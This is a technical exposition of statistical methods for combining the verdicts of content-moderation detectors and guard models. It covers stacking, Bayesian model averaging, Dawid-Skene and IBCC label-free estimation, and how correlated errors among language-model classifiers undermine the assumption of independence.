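EGARCH gets almost a third of the weight in the best pool, even though it scored 232 points below t-GARCH, a gap that would leave it with practically no weight under BMA. SV scored 88 points better than EGARCH but gets no weight. The best pool scores −9,264.8, about 53 points better than t-GARCH alone.

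The weights do not measure contribution either. Among the three models with positive weight, the larger a model's weight, the fewer points are lost when it is removed. The other two models can largely replace t-GARCH, which has the largest weight. HMNM is the hardest to replace, despite having the smallest weight. To measure what a detector contributes, an operator should therefore remove it, refit the weights and compare the scores.

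Geweke and Amisano also prove general results about which models get zero weight. The model with the better log score always gets some weight in a pool of two, but in a larger pool even the best model can get none, as happens to C in the running example. If a model gets no weight when paired with each of the others, it gets none in the full pool. The reverse does not hold, because a model can be useful in every pair and still be redundant once all the others are present.

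A forecaster could not have known the best weights in advance. When Geweke and Amisano re-estimated the weights each day using only past data, the weights moved substantially, but the pool scored −9,267.8, just 3 points lower than with the best weights. Equal weights on t-GARCH, HMNM and EGARCH scored slightly better, at −9,265.6. That comparison is biased towards equal weights, because choosing those three models required hindsight, but it shows that the exact weights mattered little once the right models were in the pool.

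### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a plain average of forecasts beats a combination with estimated "optimal" weights, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual proof of optimality treats the weights as fixed, when in practice they are estimated with error.

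Take two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. Suppose that the estimated weight w on the first forecast is independent of both forecasts and has an average value of m. The variance of the combined error is then

m²σ₁² + (1 − m)²σ₂² + 2m(1 − m)ρσ₁σ₂ + var(w) var(y₁ − y₂)

The first three terms give the variance for a fixed weight of m. The last is the variance added by estimating the weight. For example, if the variances are 1 and 1.5 and the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625. If the estimate of the weight is centred on 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, the last term is 0.01 × 2.5, or 0.025, which raises the variance to 0.625, the same as with equal weights.

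Compared with equal weights, the best fixed weight w* lowers the variance by (w* − ½)² var(y₁ − y₂), but estimating the weight raises it by var(w) var(y₁ − y₂). Estimation therefore reduces the variance overall only if the standard error of the weight is smaller than the distance between w* and one half. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, w* is exactly one half, and estimating it can only raise the variance.

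Nearly the same rule holds for the log score in the running example. If only A and B are available and 55% of the stream is explicit, the best weight for A is 0.6, and fitted weights start to beat equal ones at about 100 labelled items. If 51% is explicit, the best weight is 0.52, and fitted weights need about 2,500 items to beat equal ones. The gain is small in either case. With 55% explicit items, the best weight improves the log score only from −0.511, the score with equal weights, to −0.506.

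Claeskens and colleagues also show that a combination can be biased even when each forecast is unbiased, if the weights and the forecasts depend on the same data. Frozen detectors avoid this problem because their scores on new items do not depend on the labelled set. Claeskens and colleagues quote a 2009 study in which Smith and Wallis advise forecasters who estimate weights to ignore the correlations between errors and use inverse squared errors, as Hamill suggests. In theory this loses some accuracy, but it avoids estimating many correlations from little data.

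### COVID-19 forecasts with and without training

Early in the pandemic, *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (Bowman, Silk and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of combining British epidemic models. It scored forecasts for eleven nations and regions with the interval score, which penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome, so lower scores are better.

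| Outcome | Fitted weights, constant over time | Fitted weights, varying over time | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| Hospital admissions | 109 | 115 | 119 |
| Hospital beds occupied | 488 | 514 | 541 |
| Intensive-care beds occupied | 190 | 190 | 192 |

Constant fitted weights beat equal weights on all four outcomes, by 14% for deaths but only 1% for intensive care. Weights that varied over time never did better than constant ones. The comparison covers a short period of one epidemic, so these differences may not be typical.

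The study also tried regressions that did not require weights to be positive and sum to one. Like logistic stacking, these can correct a bias that all the models share. One of them scored 74 on admissions, far better than any of the weighted averages, but 1,183 on occupied hospital beds, more than twice as bad as equal weights. Regressions failed badly when modellers changed a model's structure or parameters, because its past forecasts were then no longer a guide to its future ones.

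Fitted weights also responded slowly to change. One model became the best for deaths in South East England on 1 May 2020, but the combinations did not give it much weight until 11 May. Equal weights could do better when a good new model arrived, because the fitted methods gave it less weight for lacking a track record. Bowman and colleagues recommend considering equal weights whenever a model is new. An operator has the same problem when a vendor updates a hosted detector, because the old weights were fitted to the previous version.

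### Recent results with many and few observations

A large recent comparison goes against the puzzle. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 ways of combining 11 forecasting models on 50 datasets. For probabilistic forecasts, the best linear combination had an average error 5.3% lower than the median of the 11 forecasts. Weights based on each model's separate performance reduced the error by 3.7%. The best nonlinear combination was 1.1% worse than the median, so more flexibility did not always help. Combining several combination methods in a further layer cut the error by 5.5%, but typically took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 11 seconds for the linear method.

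Bosch and colleagues suggest that the older findings came from small datasets, simpler statistical models and forecasts of single values. Their own 50 datasets contain about 90,000 series and 110 million observations, and a method can learn one set of weights from many series at once. Standard errors should then be small, and under that condition the formula predicts that estimating the weights will help.

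The tests by Vassend are closer to moderation because they combine six classifiers with yes/no outcomes. These are average log scores on held-out data for four of the twelve datasets:

| Cases in the dataset | Exponentiated separate scores | Stacking | Logistic stacking | Vassend's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | −0.272 | −0.287 | −0.705 | −0.270 |
| 99 | −0.283 | −0.286 | −0.334 | −0.275 |
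| 299 | −0.513 | −0.512 | −0.523 | −0.512 |
| 30,161 | −0.345 | −0.321 | −0.334 | −0.326 |

With 65 cases, logistic stacking did worse than giving every case a probability of 0.5, which would score −0.693. Ordinary stacking was much safer but still did worse than weights calculated by exponentiating each model's separate score, as in pseudo-BMA. By 299 cases the disadvantage had disappeared, and in the largest dataset stacking did clearly better. Frozen detectors, which do not learn from the labelled set, might need fewer labels. The results table omits equal weights, so it does not show whether any of these methods would have beaten a plain average.

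### From forecasts to harm labels

The rule about standard errors applies to detectors. With 200 labelled items, the standard error of A's weight in a pool with B is about 0.07, so if the best weight lies between 0.43 and 0.57, an operator would on average do better with equal weights than with estimated ones. The weather results also suggest recalibrating each detector before spending much effort on weights.

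Forecasting and content moderation differ mainly in how they obtain outcomes. A thermometer gives a reading for every temperature forecast, whichever model was right, and the forecaster can refit the weights each day with little effort. A moderation team has to pay people to label items, choose which items to send them, and settle their disagreements. The cost keeps labelled sets small, which increases estimation error. Disagreements and the selection of items can also bias the weights, and collecting more labels in the same way does not remove that bias.

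Suppose annotators in the running example label every explicit item correctly but get one coded item in ten wrong because they do not know the code words. Stacking then gives A a weight of 0.62 and B 0.38, however many labels the operator buys. B loses weight because it is right about items that the annotators misread. Leaving out disputed items could also favour A if most disputes concern coded wording, because this would remove items on which B is strong.

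Biased selection of labelled items can do more damage. If the labelled set comes from user reports, and users report explicit items three times as often as coded ones, three quarters of the labelled items will be explicit. Stacking then gives A all the weight. On the real stream, A scores −0.655, while an equal mix of A and B, which needs no labels, scores −0.511. An operator who knew the reporting rates could correct for this by counting each coded item three times. Labelling a random sample of the stream would also work, but on a platform where 1% of items are harmful, 1,000 labels would include only about ten harmful items.

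## Combining verdicts under conditional independence

Stacking and BMA both average the detectors' probabilities. Another Bayesian approach treats each verdict as evidence about the label and multiplies the likelihoods, so several weak signals can combine into a strong one. Some versions also estimate each detector's reliability without any labels, which is useful when harmful items are rare and labels are expensive. Both the multiplication and the label-free estimates assume that the verdicts are conditionally independent given the label.

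### One likelihood ratio per verdict

The rule works with odds, so a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. If v is the full set of verdicts on an item, Bayes' theorem gives

P(harmful | v) / P(harmless | v) = [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] × [P(v | harmful) / P(v | harmless)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate. The second is hard to estimate directly, because ten detectors can produce 1,024 different patterns of verdicts. Under conditional independence, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of the separate verdicts, so

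posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR_K

Each *likelihood ratio* LR_k is the probability that detector k gives its verdict to a harmful item, divided by the probability that it gives the same verdict to a harmless one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each verdict raises or lowers the log odds by a fixed amount.

A detector therefore has two weights, one for its flags and one for its passes. At Llama Guard 4's BELLS-O error rates, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.704/0.020, or about 35, while a pass divides them by about 3.3. An operator should trust its flags much more than its passes, and a single stacking weight can't represent that difference.

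With yes/no verdicts, the rule amounts to a weighted vote. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both labels moves the log odds by 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time moves them by 0.85. One 90% detector therefore outweighs two 70% detectors but not three.

These weights reverse the stacking result in the running example. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B each flag half the harmful items and half the harmless ones, so their verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 1 and receive no weight. C is always right and decides every case, although stacking gave it a weight of zero. The results differ because verdicts discard the confidence that made A and B useful. An operator could recover that information by sorting each detector's scores into bands and calculating a likelihood ratio for each band.

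### Three flags at a base rate of 1%

Suppose that 1% of items are harmful and that each of three detectors catches 90% of harmful items and clears 90% of harmless ones. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If all three detectors flag an item, the odds that it is harmful are 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/99, or 7.36, which is a probability of 88%.

Now suppose the second and third detectors copy the first. Once the first has flagged an item, the other two will always flag it, whether or not it is harmful, so their flags have a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the item is harmful are 9/99, and the correct probability is 8.3%.

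| Verdicts | Probability of harm if independent | Probability of harm if two are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags | 88% | 8.3% |
| Two flags, one pass | 8.3% | cannot occur |
| One flag, two passes | 0.11% | cannot occur |
| Three passes | 0.0014% | 0.11% |

In 100,000 items, three independent detectors would all flag 729 harmful items and 99 harmless ones. Three copies of one detector would all flag 900 harmful items and 9,900 harmless ones. An operator who automatically removed every item with an estimated probability of harm above 80% would then remove 9,900 harmless items, believing that 88% of removals were correct. Among items that all three copies clear, harm is about 80 times as common as the rule predicts.

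Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 items with expert labels for toxicity, of which 650 were toxic. Applying the product rule to each model's separate error rates gives three flags a likelihood ratio of about 68. But the models unanimously flagged 26.2% of toxic items and 4.3% of non-toxic ones, so the actual ratio is about 6.1. A flag from GPT-4 alone has a ratio of 6.2, so agreement from the other two added no evidence of toxicity.

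Under independence, about one of the 350 non-toxic items would get three flags, but 15 did, a gap too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. The likelihood ratio of 6.1 is still rough because 15 is a small count. On a platform with a 1% base rate and the same error rates, the probability of harm after three flags would be 5.8%, but the product rule would give 41%.

### Dawid and Skene's hidden labels

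The calculations so far assume that the operator knows each detector's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these rates when nobody knows the true labels. Their application was medicine, where patient records contain errors and a patient's true response may be unavailable.

In this model, each item has a hidden label, which is harmful with probability equal to the base rate. Each detector has a *confusion matrix*, a table of probabilities with one row per true label and one column per verdict. The row for harmful items might be 0.9 for a flag and 0.1 for a pass. The detector draws its verdict from the row that matches the hidden label, independently of the other detectors. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that this is a naive Bayes model, a classifier that treats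 its inputs as independent given the class.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model by estimating labels and error rates in turn. It starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote, and estimates each confusion matrix as if the guesses were true. It then applies the product rule with those matrices to get a new probability of harm for every item. When the algorithm re-estimates the matrices and the base rate, an item with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

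The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found that this sometimes happened when they started the algorithm from the majority vote.

### Independent Bayesian classifier combination

Ghahramani and Kim (2003), in *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, added priors to Dawid and Skene's model and called the result independent Bayesian classifier combination (IBCC). Kim and Ghahramani (2012) later published the work under the same title. Unlike BMA, IBCC does not assume that one of the detectors is the true model. A detector can also be a human moderator.

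Priors help because the unmodified algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for these models, warns of this problem. If a detector happens to flag all ten items that the algorithm considers harmful, its estimated miss rate is zero. If that detector then passes an item, the item's estimated probability of harm falls to zero, whatever the other detectors found.

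IBCC instead gives each row of each confusion matrix a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a few imaginary observations. If the prior for harmful items counts as two flags and one pass, a detector that flags all ten of ten harmful items has a posterior mean catch rate of 12/13, or 92%. Larger imaginary counts for correct verdicts encode the belief that detectors are better than chance. IBCC puts a similar prior on the base rate.

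The method then infers the labels, the matrices and the base rate together. Ghahramani and Kim used Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, in *Bayesian Combination of Multiple, Imperfect Classifiers*, used a faster variational approximation. Each round has four steps:

1. For each item and each possible label, add the expected log of the base rate to the expected log probability of every verdict.
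2. Convert the totals into a probability of harm for the item.
3. Sum these probabilities over all items to get fractional counts of each detector's flags and passes on harmful and harmless items.
4. Add the counts to the imaginary observations to update the matrices and the base rate.

The method outputs a distribution for each matrix, so an operator can see which error rates remain uncertain. If a detector has not scored an item, the method leaves out that detector's term. This lets an operator run a slow detector on only part of the stream.

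Known labels fit easily into the same scheme. Ghahramani and Kim fixed the labels of their validation items and inferred the rest. In early experiments, this seemed to work better than treating the human labels as one more imperfect classifier.

In their test on satellite images, four classifiers of different types had error rates between 14.2% and 25.6%. Combining them by majority vote gave an error rate of 14.6%, and IBCC gave 12.4%. When they combined four classifiers of one type, trained on separate data, both methods had error rates of about 15%. Those four were similarly accurate, so there was little reason to weight their votes differently.

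### How agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any right answers. But if errors are independent, accurate detectors agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose that half of all items are harmful and that each detector is equally accurate on both labels. If a_i is detector i's accuracy, let s_i = 2a_i − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect detector. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, and this works out as

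2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s_i s_j

Suppose that detectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If sᵢ is twice detector i's accuracy minus one, the products s₁s₂, s₁s₃ and s₂s₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so detector 1 is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for detector 2 and 70% for detector 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the operator must also assume that most detectors are better than chance.

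Parisi and colleagues generalised this idea to many classifiers and any base rate. They showed that under conditional independence, the covariance between two classifiers' verdicts is proportional to the product of a similar accuracy term for each. The classifiers can then be ranked by their entries in the leading eigenvector of the corrected covariance matrix, which captures the main shared pattern in the verdicts. In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 unlabelled items, the top-ranked classifier was the most accurate one in at least 80% of runs. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also used the joint verdicts of three classifiers at a time to estimate the accuracies themselves.

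Verdicts from two detectors alone are not enough to estimate the model. They form four patterns, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each detector. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to two language-model classifiers, but set the starting values with 400 human labels and used priors that favoured accurate classifiers.

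Three detectors supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the error rates but leaves none for testing whether the errors are independent.

### When a correlated majority passes for the truth

Suppose that detector 1 is 90% accurate, detector 2 is 70% accurate and detector 3 is a copy of detector 2. Detector 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and detectors 2 and 3 always agree. The same equations now give an accuracy of 100% for detectors 2 and 3 and 66% for detector 1. The model fits the verdicts exactly, so the operator could not detect the error from the unlabelled data.

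The running example goes wrong in a different way. A and B always give opposite verdicts, and C's verdicts are unrelated to either. The Dawid-Skene model fits these verdicts best when its hidden labels match A's verdicts or, equally well, B's. If they match A's, A looks perfect, B looks always wrong and C looks like a coin toss, even though C is the only detector that is always right. This fit makes each item's verdicts twice as probable as the true labels do, so collecting more unlabelled items only increases its advantage over the true labels.

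A correlated group can determine the leading eigenvector without being a majority. Parisi and colleagues studied a "cartel" of classifiers that predict some target other than the truth, as a group of guard models might if they all reacted to profanity rather than to harm. When that target is unrelated to the truth, the group with the larger sum of (2a − 1)² determines the leading eigenvector. Here a is a member's balanced accuracy in predicting its own group's target, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative items.

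Squaring 2 × accuracy − 1 for each detector and adding the results gives 1.75 for seven honest detectors with 75% balanced accuracy, and 2.43 for three cartel members that predict their target with 95% accuracy. With enough data, the eigenvector method would therefore give all the weight to the cartel, while a plain majority vote would still mostly match the seven honest detectors. Against smaller or looser cartels, however, the eigenvector method did much better than majority voting in simulations.

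Correlated errors are a serious concern for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that when nine models judged the same items, all nine were wrong on 51 of them, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Without independence or some substitute for it, verdicts alone cannot be used to estimate how much content is harmful. Chen and colleagues prove that any pattern of verdicts is compatible with any base rate from 0 to 100%, because the detectors might be responding to something unrelated to the label. Measured error rates narrow the range even if the errors are correlated. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the items in their toxicity data and caught 79.5% of the toxic ones, so at most 0.562/0.795, or 70.7%, could be toxic. Its accuracy on non-toxic items implies a minimum of 49.7%, and the true figure was 65%.

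Even a few labels are therefore valuable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the classifiers' accuracy and shared mistakes.

### Supernovae and volunteers who change

IBCC can work very well when its assumption is closer to the truth. Simpson and colleagues tested it on Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers judged whether images showed a supernova, an exploding star. The test used 963 images and 1,705 volunteers. IBCC was not given the true labels, which came from later measurements of the objects' light. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random supernova above a random non-supernova.

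| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted majority vote | 0.738 |
| Average volunteer score | 0.754 |
| Weighted sum of scores | 0.772 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.781 |
| IBCC with Gibbs sampling | 0.913 |
| IBCC with variational approximation | 0.984 |

The variational version took 13 seconds and the sampler took 349. Both fit essentially the same model, and the sampler should in principle be more exact, so it may have scored lower because it had not fully converged.

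The confusion matrices help explain IBCC's large lead. Simpson and colleagues found five groups of volunteers with different habits. One group almost always answered "not a supernova", and another almost never did. A majority vote counts these near-automatic answers in full, while IBCC gives them likelihood ratios close to 1. Guard models might differ similarly, since some flag far more content than others. But guard models trained on similar data probably make less independent errors than volunteers who work separately, so IBCC's gains would probably be smaller with guard models.

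A longer version of the work, *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012), lets each volunteer's confusion matrix drift over time, so recent answers count for more than old ones. The same idea would suit hosted detectors that vendors update without notice. Suppose an update cuts a detector's catch rate from 90% to 60%. After 1,000 harmful items before the update and 100 after it, a fixed matrix would still show a catch rate of about 87%, while a drifting one could move much closer to 60%.

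Without labels, however, the method can only show that a detector has changed relative to the others. If two detectors share a base model and deteriorate together, a third, unchanged detector may appear to have become worse.

### Which methods need the assumption

The table shows the results of applying several methods to the example with a 1% base rate. These results assume that each detector reports calibrated probabilities, so that a flag means an 8.3% chance of harm, and that the operator has plenty of data.

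| Method | Assumes conditional independence | Needs labels | Three flags, independent (correct: 88%) | Three flags, copies (correct: 8.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule with measured error rates | Yes | Yes | 88% | 88% |
| Dawid-Skene or IBCC without labels | Yes | No | 88% | nearly 100% |
| BMA or stacking with a linear pool | No | Yes | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Logistic stacking | No | Yes | 88% | 8.3% |

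The label-free methods do worst when detectors are copies of one another, because they assume independence both to estimate the error rates and to combine the verdicts. If three detectors always agree, these methods estimate that none of them makes errors. With labels, an operator can measure each detector's error rates separately, however correlated the detectors are, so only the combining step still requires independence.

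Stacking with a linear pool avoids both problems, but a weighted average of three 8.3% probabilities is still 8.3%, so it cannot add up independent evidence.

Logistic stacking gets both cases right because its coefficients adjust to the overlap between detectors. But it needs enough harmful items to distinguish independent detectors from copies, and a random sample contains few at a 1% base rate. The prior or penalty on the coefficients would then largely determine whether three flags implied an 88% or an 8.3% probability of harm.

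## How correlated detectors' errors are

An operator with enough labels can measure how far real detectors' errors are from the independence that multiplying likelihood ratios assumes.

### The joint miss rate

Take only the harmful items. Give each detector a 1 for every item it misses and a 0 for every item it catches. The *error correlation*, phi (φ), is the ordinary correlation between two detectors' lists of ones and zeros. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the definition of a correlation gives

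P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the correction for correlation. If each detector misses 10% of harmful items, the square root is 0.09, and the joint miss rate is 1% if phi is 0 and 5.5% if phi is 0.5.

In the running example, A misses the coded half of the harmful items and B misses the explicit half. Their phi is −1, and their joint miss rate is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero. C never misses, so its phi with any other detector is undefined.

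The same formula applies to false alarms, where a positive correlation can help. Suppose an operator blocks anything that either of two detectors flags, and each flags 10% of harmless items. The operator blocks 19% of harmless items if phi is 0, but only 14.5% if phi is 0.5, because more of the false alarms overlap.

Phi is hard to compare across pairs of detectors because it can reach 1 only if both detectors in a pair have the same error rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two detectors with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time. Even at that maximum, when the weaker detector makes every error the better one makes, phi is only 0.69.

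An operator should also calculate phi separately for harmful and harmless items. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of harmful items and flag 30% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent given the label. If half the items are harmful, phi over all items is still 0.11, because both detectors make more errors on harmless items.

### The effective number of detectors

The *effective number of detectors* turns phi into a count. If k detectors have the same error rate and every pair has the same phi, it is

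k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each detector's list of ones and zeros has variance v, the share of detectors that err on a random item has variance v/n for n independent detectors and v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k for k correlated ones. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the effective number, which approaches 1/φ as k grows. Hossain and colleagues describe this limit as a ceiling on the effective size of a panel.

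| Phi | Joint miss rate of two detectors that each miss 10% | Effective number of 3 | Effective number of 9 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high effective number does not guarantee that a vote among the detectors is useful. Exactly one of A and B errs on every item, so the share that errs never varies and their effective number is infinite, but a vote between them always ties.

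The effective number also does not give the chance that every detector misses the same item. Suppose that all detectors miss the same 5.3% of harmful items, and that each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and phi is 0.5. Ten such detectors have an effective number of 1.8, and 1.8 independent detectors would jointly miss about 1.5% of harmful items. But all ten miss 5.3%, barely less than the 5.5% that any two of them both miss.

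### Why detectors might fail together

Shared training data is the most familiar explanation for correlated errors. Two guard models trained on the same examples have the same gaps and may have picked up the same accidental patterns. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a paper on choosing models for an ensemble, states as a premise that models with similar training data or architectures tend to make correlated errors.

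Two guards could make correlated errors even if their training sets have no items in common, because the sets could still have the same structure. In most collections of model responses, nearly every harmful response is harmful from the start, so a guard can score well by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested this with matched pairs of one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. After training on data with the usual structure, the paper's guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Other guards trained on such data could learn the same shortcut.

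If one large model labels the training data for two detectors, both can learn its mistakes, even if they train on different items. Detectors fine-tuned from the same base model also start with the same gaps, such as poor knowledge of slang or of a less common language.

Similar policies are another possible cause. If two vendors' policies both leave out misinformation, both detectors will tend to miss it on a platform that counts it as harmful. Lenin and colleagues deliberately use the same 46 policies for the guard that screens prompts and the one that screens responses. This makes the verdicts easier to compare and audit, but harms that the policies omit could get past both guards.

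Some items are hard for most detectors. In the 2024 audit of commercial services, Amazon Comprehend and Perspective both missed far more hateful items in a largely implicit dataset than in a mostly explicit one. If half of a platform's hateful items resembled each dataset and the two services erred independently within each half, the audit's miss rates would still give a phi of 0.26 across all the hateful items. But difficulty also depends on the detector, since coded items are hard for A and easy for B.

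Wrong labels can make detectors' errors look correlated when they are not. When a label is wrong, two detectors that give the right verdict both appear to err. If two detectors err independently on 10% of items each and 5% of the labels are wrong, each appears to err on 14% of items, and phi appears to be 0.25. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors on benchmarks, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy. Both problems would tend to inflate phi between good detectors.

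### Overlaps in guard models' training

Developers report extensive reuse of data. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained GuardReasoner on about 127,500 items from WildGuard, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat, with 68% coming from WildGuard. They gave GPT-4o the existing labels, had it write reasoning to justify them, and trained the new guard to imitate that reasoning. All three versions of GuardReasoner use Llama base models, as do Meta's Llama Guard models.

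ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues' guard for specialised fields, takes about 65% of its training items from general sources. These include two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0. Labels from OpenAI's moderation service guided the sampling from the conversations. If that service misses a type of harm, the harmful part of the sample may contain few examples of it.

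GPT-4o wrote ExpGuard's harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max then assigned the categories. Choi and colleagues chose models from three developers to reduce shared biases, which works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Lenin and colleagues also trained a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on about 1.06 million conversations from PolyGuardMix, the dataset behind the PolyGuard models. An operator running WildGuard, GuardReasoner, PolyGuard and multilingual HaloGuard would therefore have four models but closer to two main sources of training examples. This overlap makes shared errors plausible but does not show how common they are.

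### Independence given the item

Some researchers assume independence given the *item*, which is a much weaker assumption than independence given the label. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) use this assumption to decide which language-model classifiers to query and when to stop. They reason that each call to a model uses fresh randomness, so once the item is fixed, one model's random draw gives no information about the next model's.

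Eight classifiers each judged 20 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, 100 times per prompt. The correlation between two classifiers' answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts, ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 across pairs. A joint test of all eight classifiers rejected independence on only one of the 20 prompts, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Pooling the answers from all the prompts produced correlations as high as 0.69.

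These results are compatible because items differ. Let m₁(z) and m₂(z) be the probabilities that two detectors miss harmful item z on a single call. If the calls are independent once the item is fixed, then over all harmful items

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(m₁(z), m₂(z))

where the covariance is taken across items. For example, suppose each detector misses 2% of the time on the easiest 80% of harmful items and 42% of the time on the other 20%. Each misses 10% overall. They jointly miss 3.6%, which means a phi of 0.28 given the label, even though their calls are perfectly independent given the item.

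The product rule needs the classifiers' verdicts to be independent given the label alone, because an operator who sees only the verdicts does not know how hard the item is. The 0.69 figure is a correlation between answers rather than errors, calculated over harmful and harmless prompts together, so it does not measure how badly that assumption fails. Classifiers that recognise harm will agree across such a mixture even if their errors are unrelated.

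Averaging repeated calls to one detector removes only the error that varies between calls on the same item. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this limit using rough numerical estimates instead of harm verdicts. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions. After they accounted for the question and the run, errors within a team of identical models were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). But for the median model, 91% of the variance in errors came from a component that was the same every time the model answered a given question.

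Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimate that 30 such answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had an average correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

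### Shared errors among language models

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across pairs of models. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

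This measure is how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Unlike phi, it doesn't measure whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. For yes/no verdicts it would always be 100%, because there is only one way to be wrong. The study shows that models share misconceptions, but an operator can't put its figures into the joint-miss formula.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on Helm when both models came from the same company. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, while Helm lacked consistent architecture data. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm.

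One explanation is that better models are converging on similar representations of the world. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer are scored as making the same mistake, and questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports phi for language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), not for harm. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, each labeled by the majority view of 100 people. The mean phi across the 36 pairs was 0.391, ranging from 0.161 to 0.603, which gave the nine models an effective number of 2.18. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other inference datasets.

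The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. A simulation that kept each model's error rates at three levels of difficulty, but made the errors independent, predicted about 94% for the majority vote. The models also shared a bias. In about half of the cases where every model was wrong, they had wrongly called two sentences contradictory.

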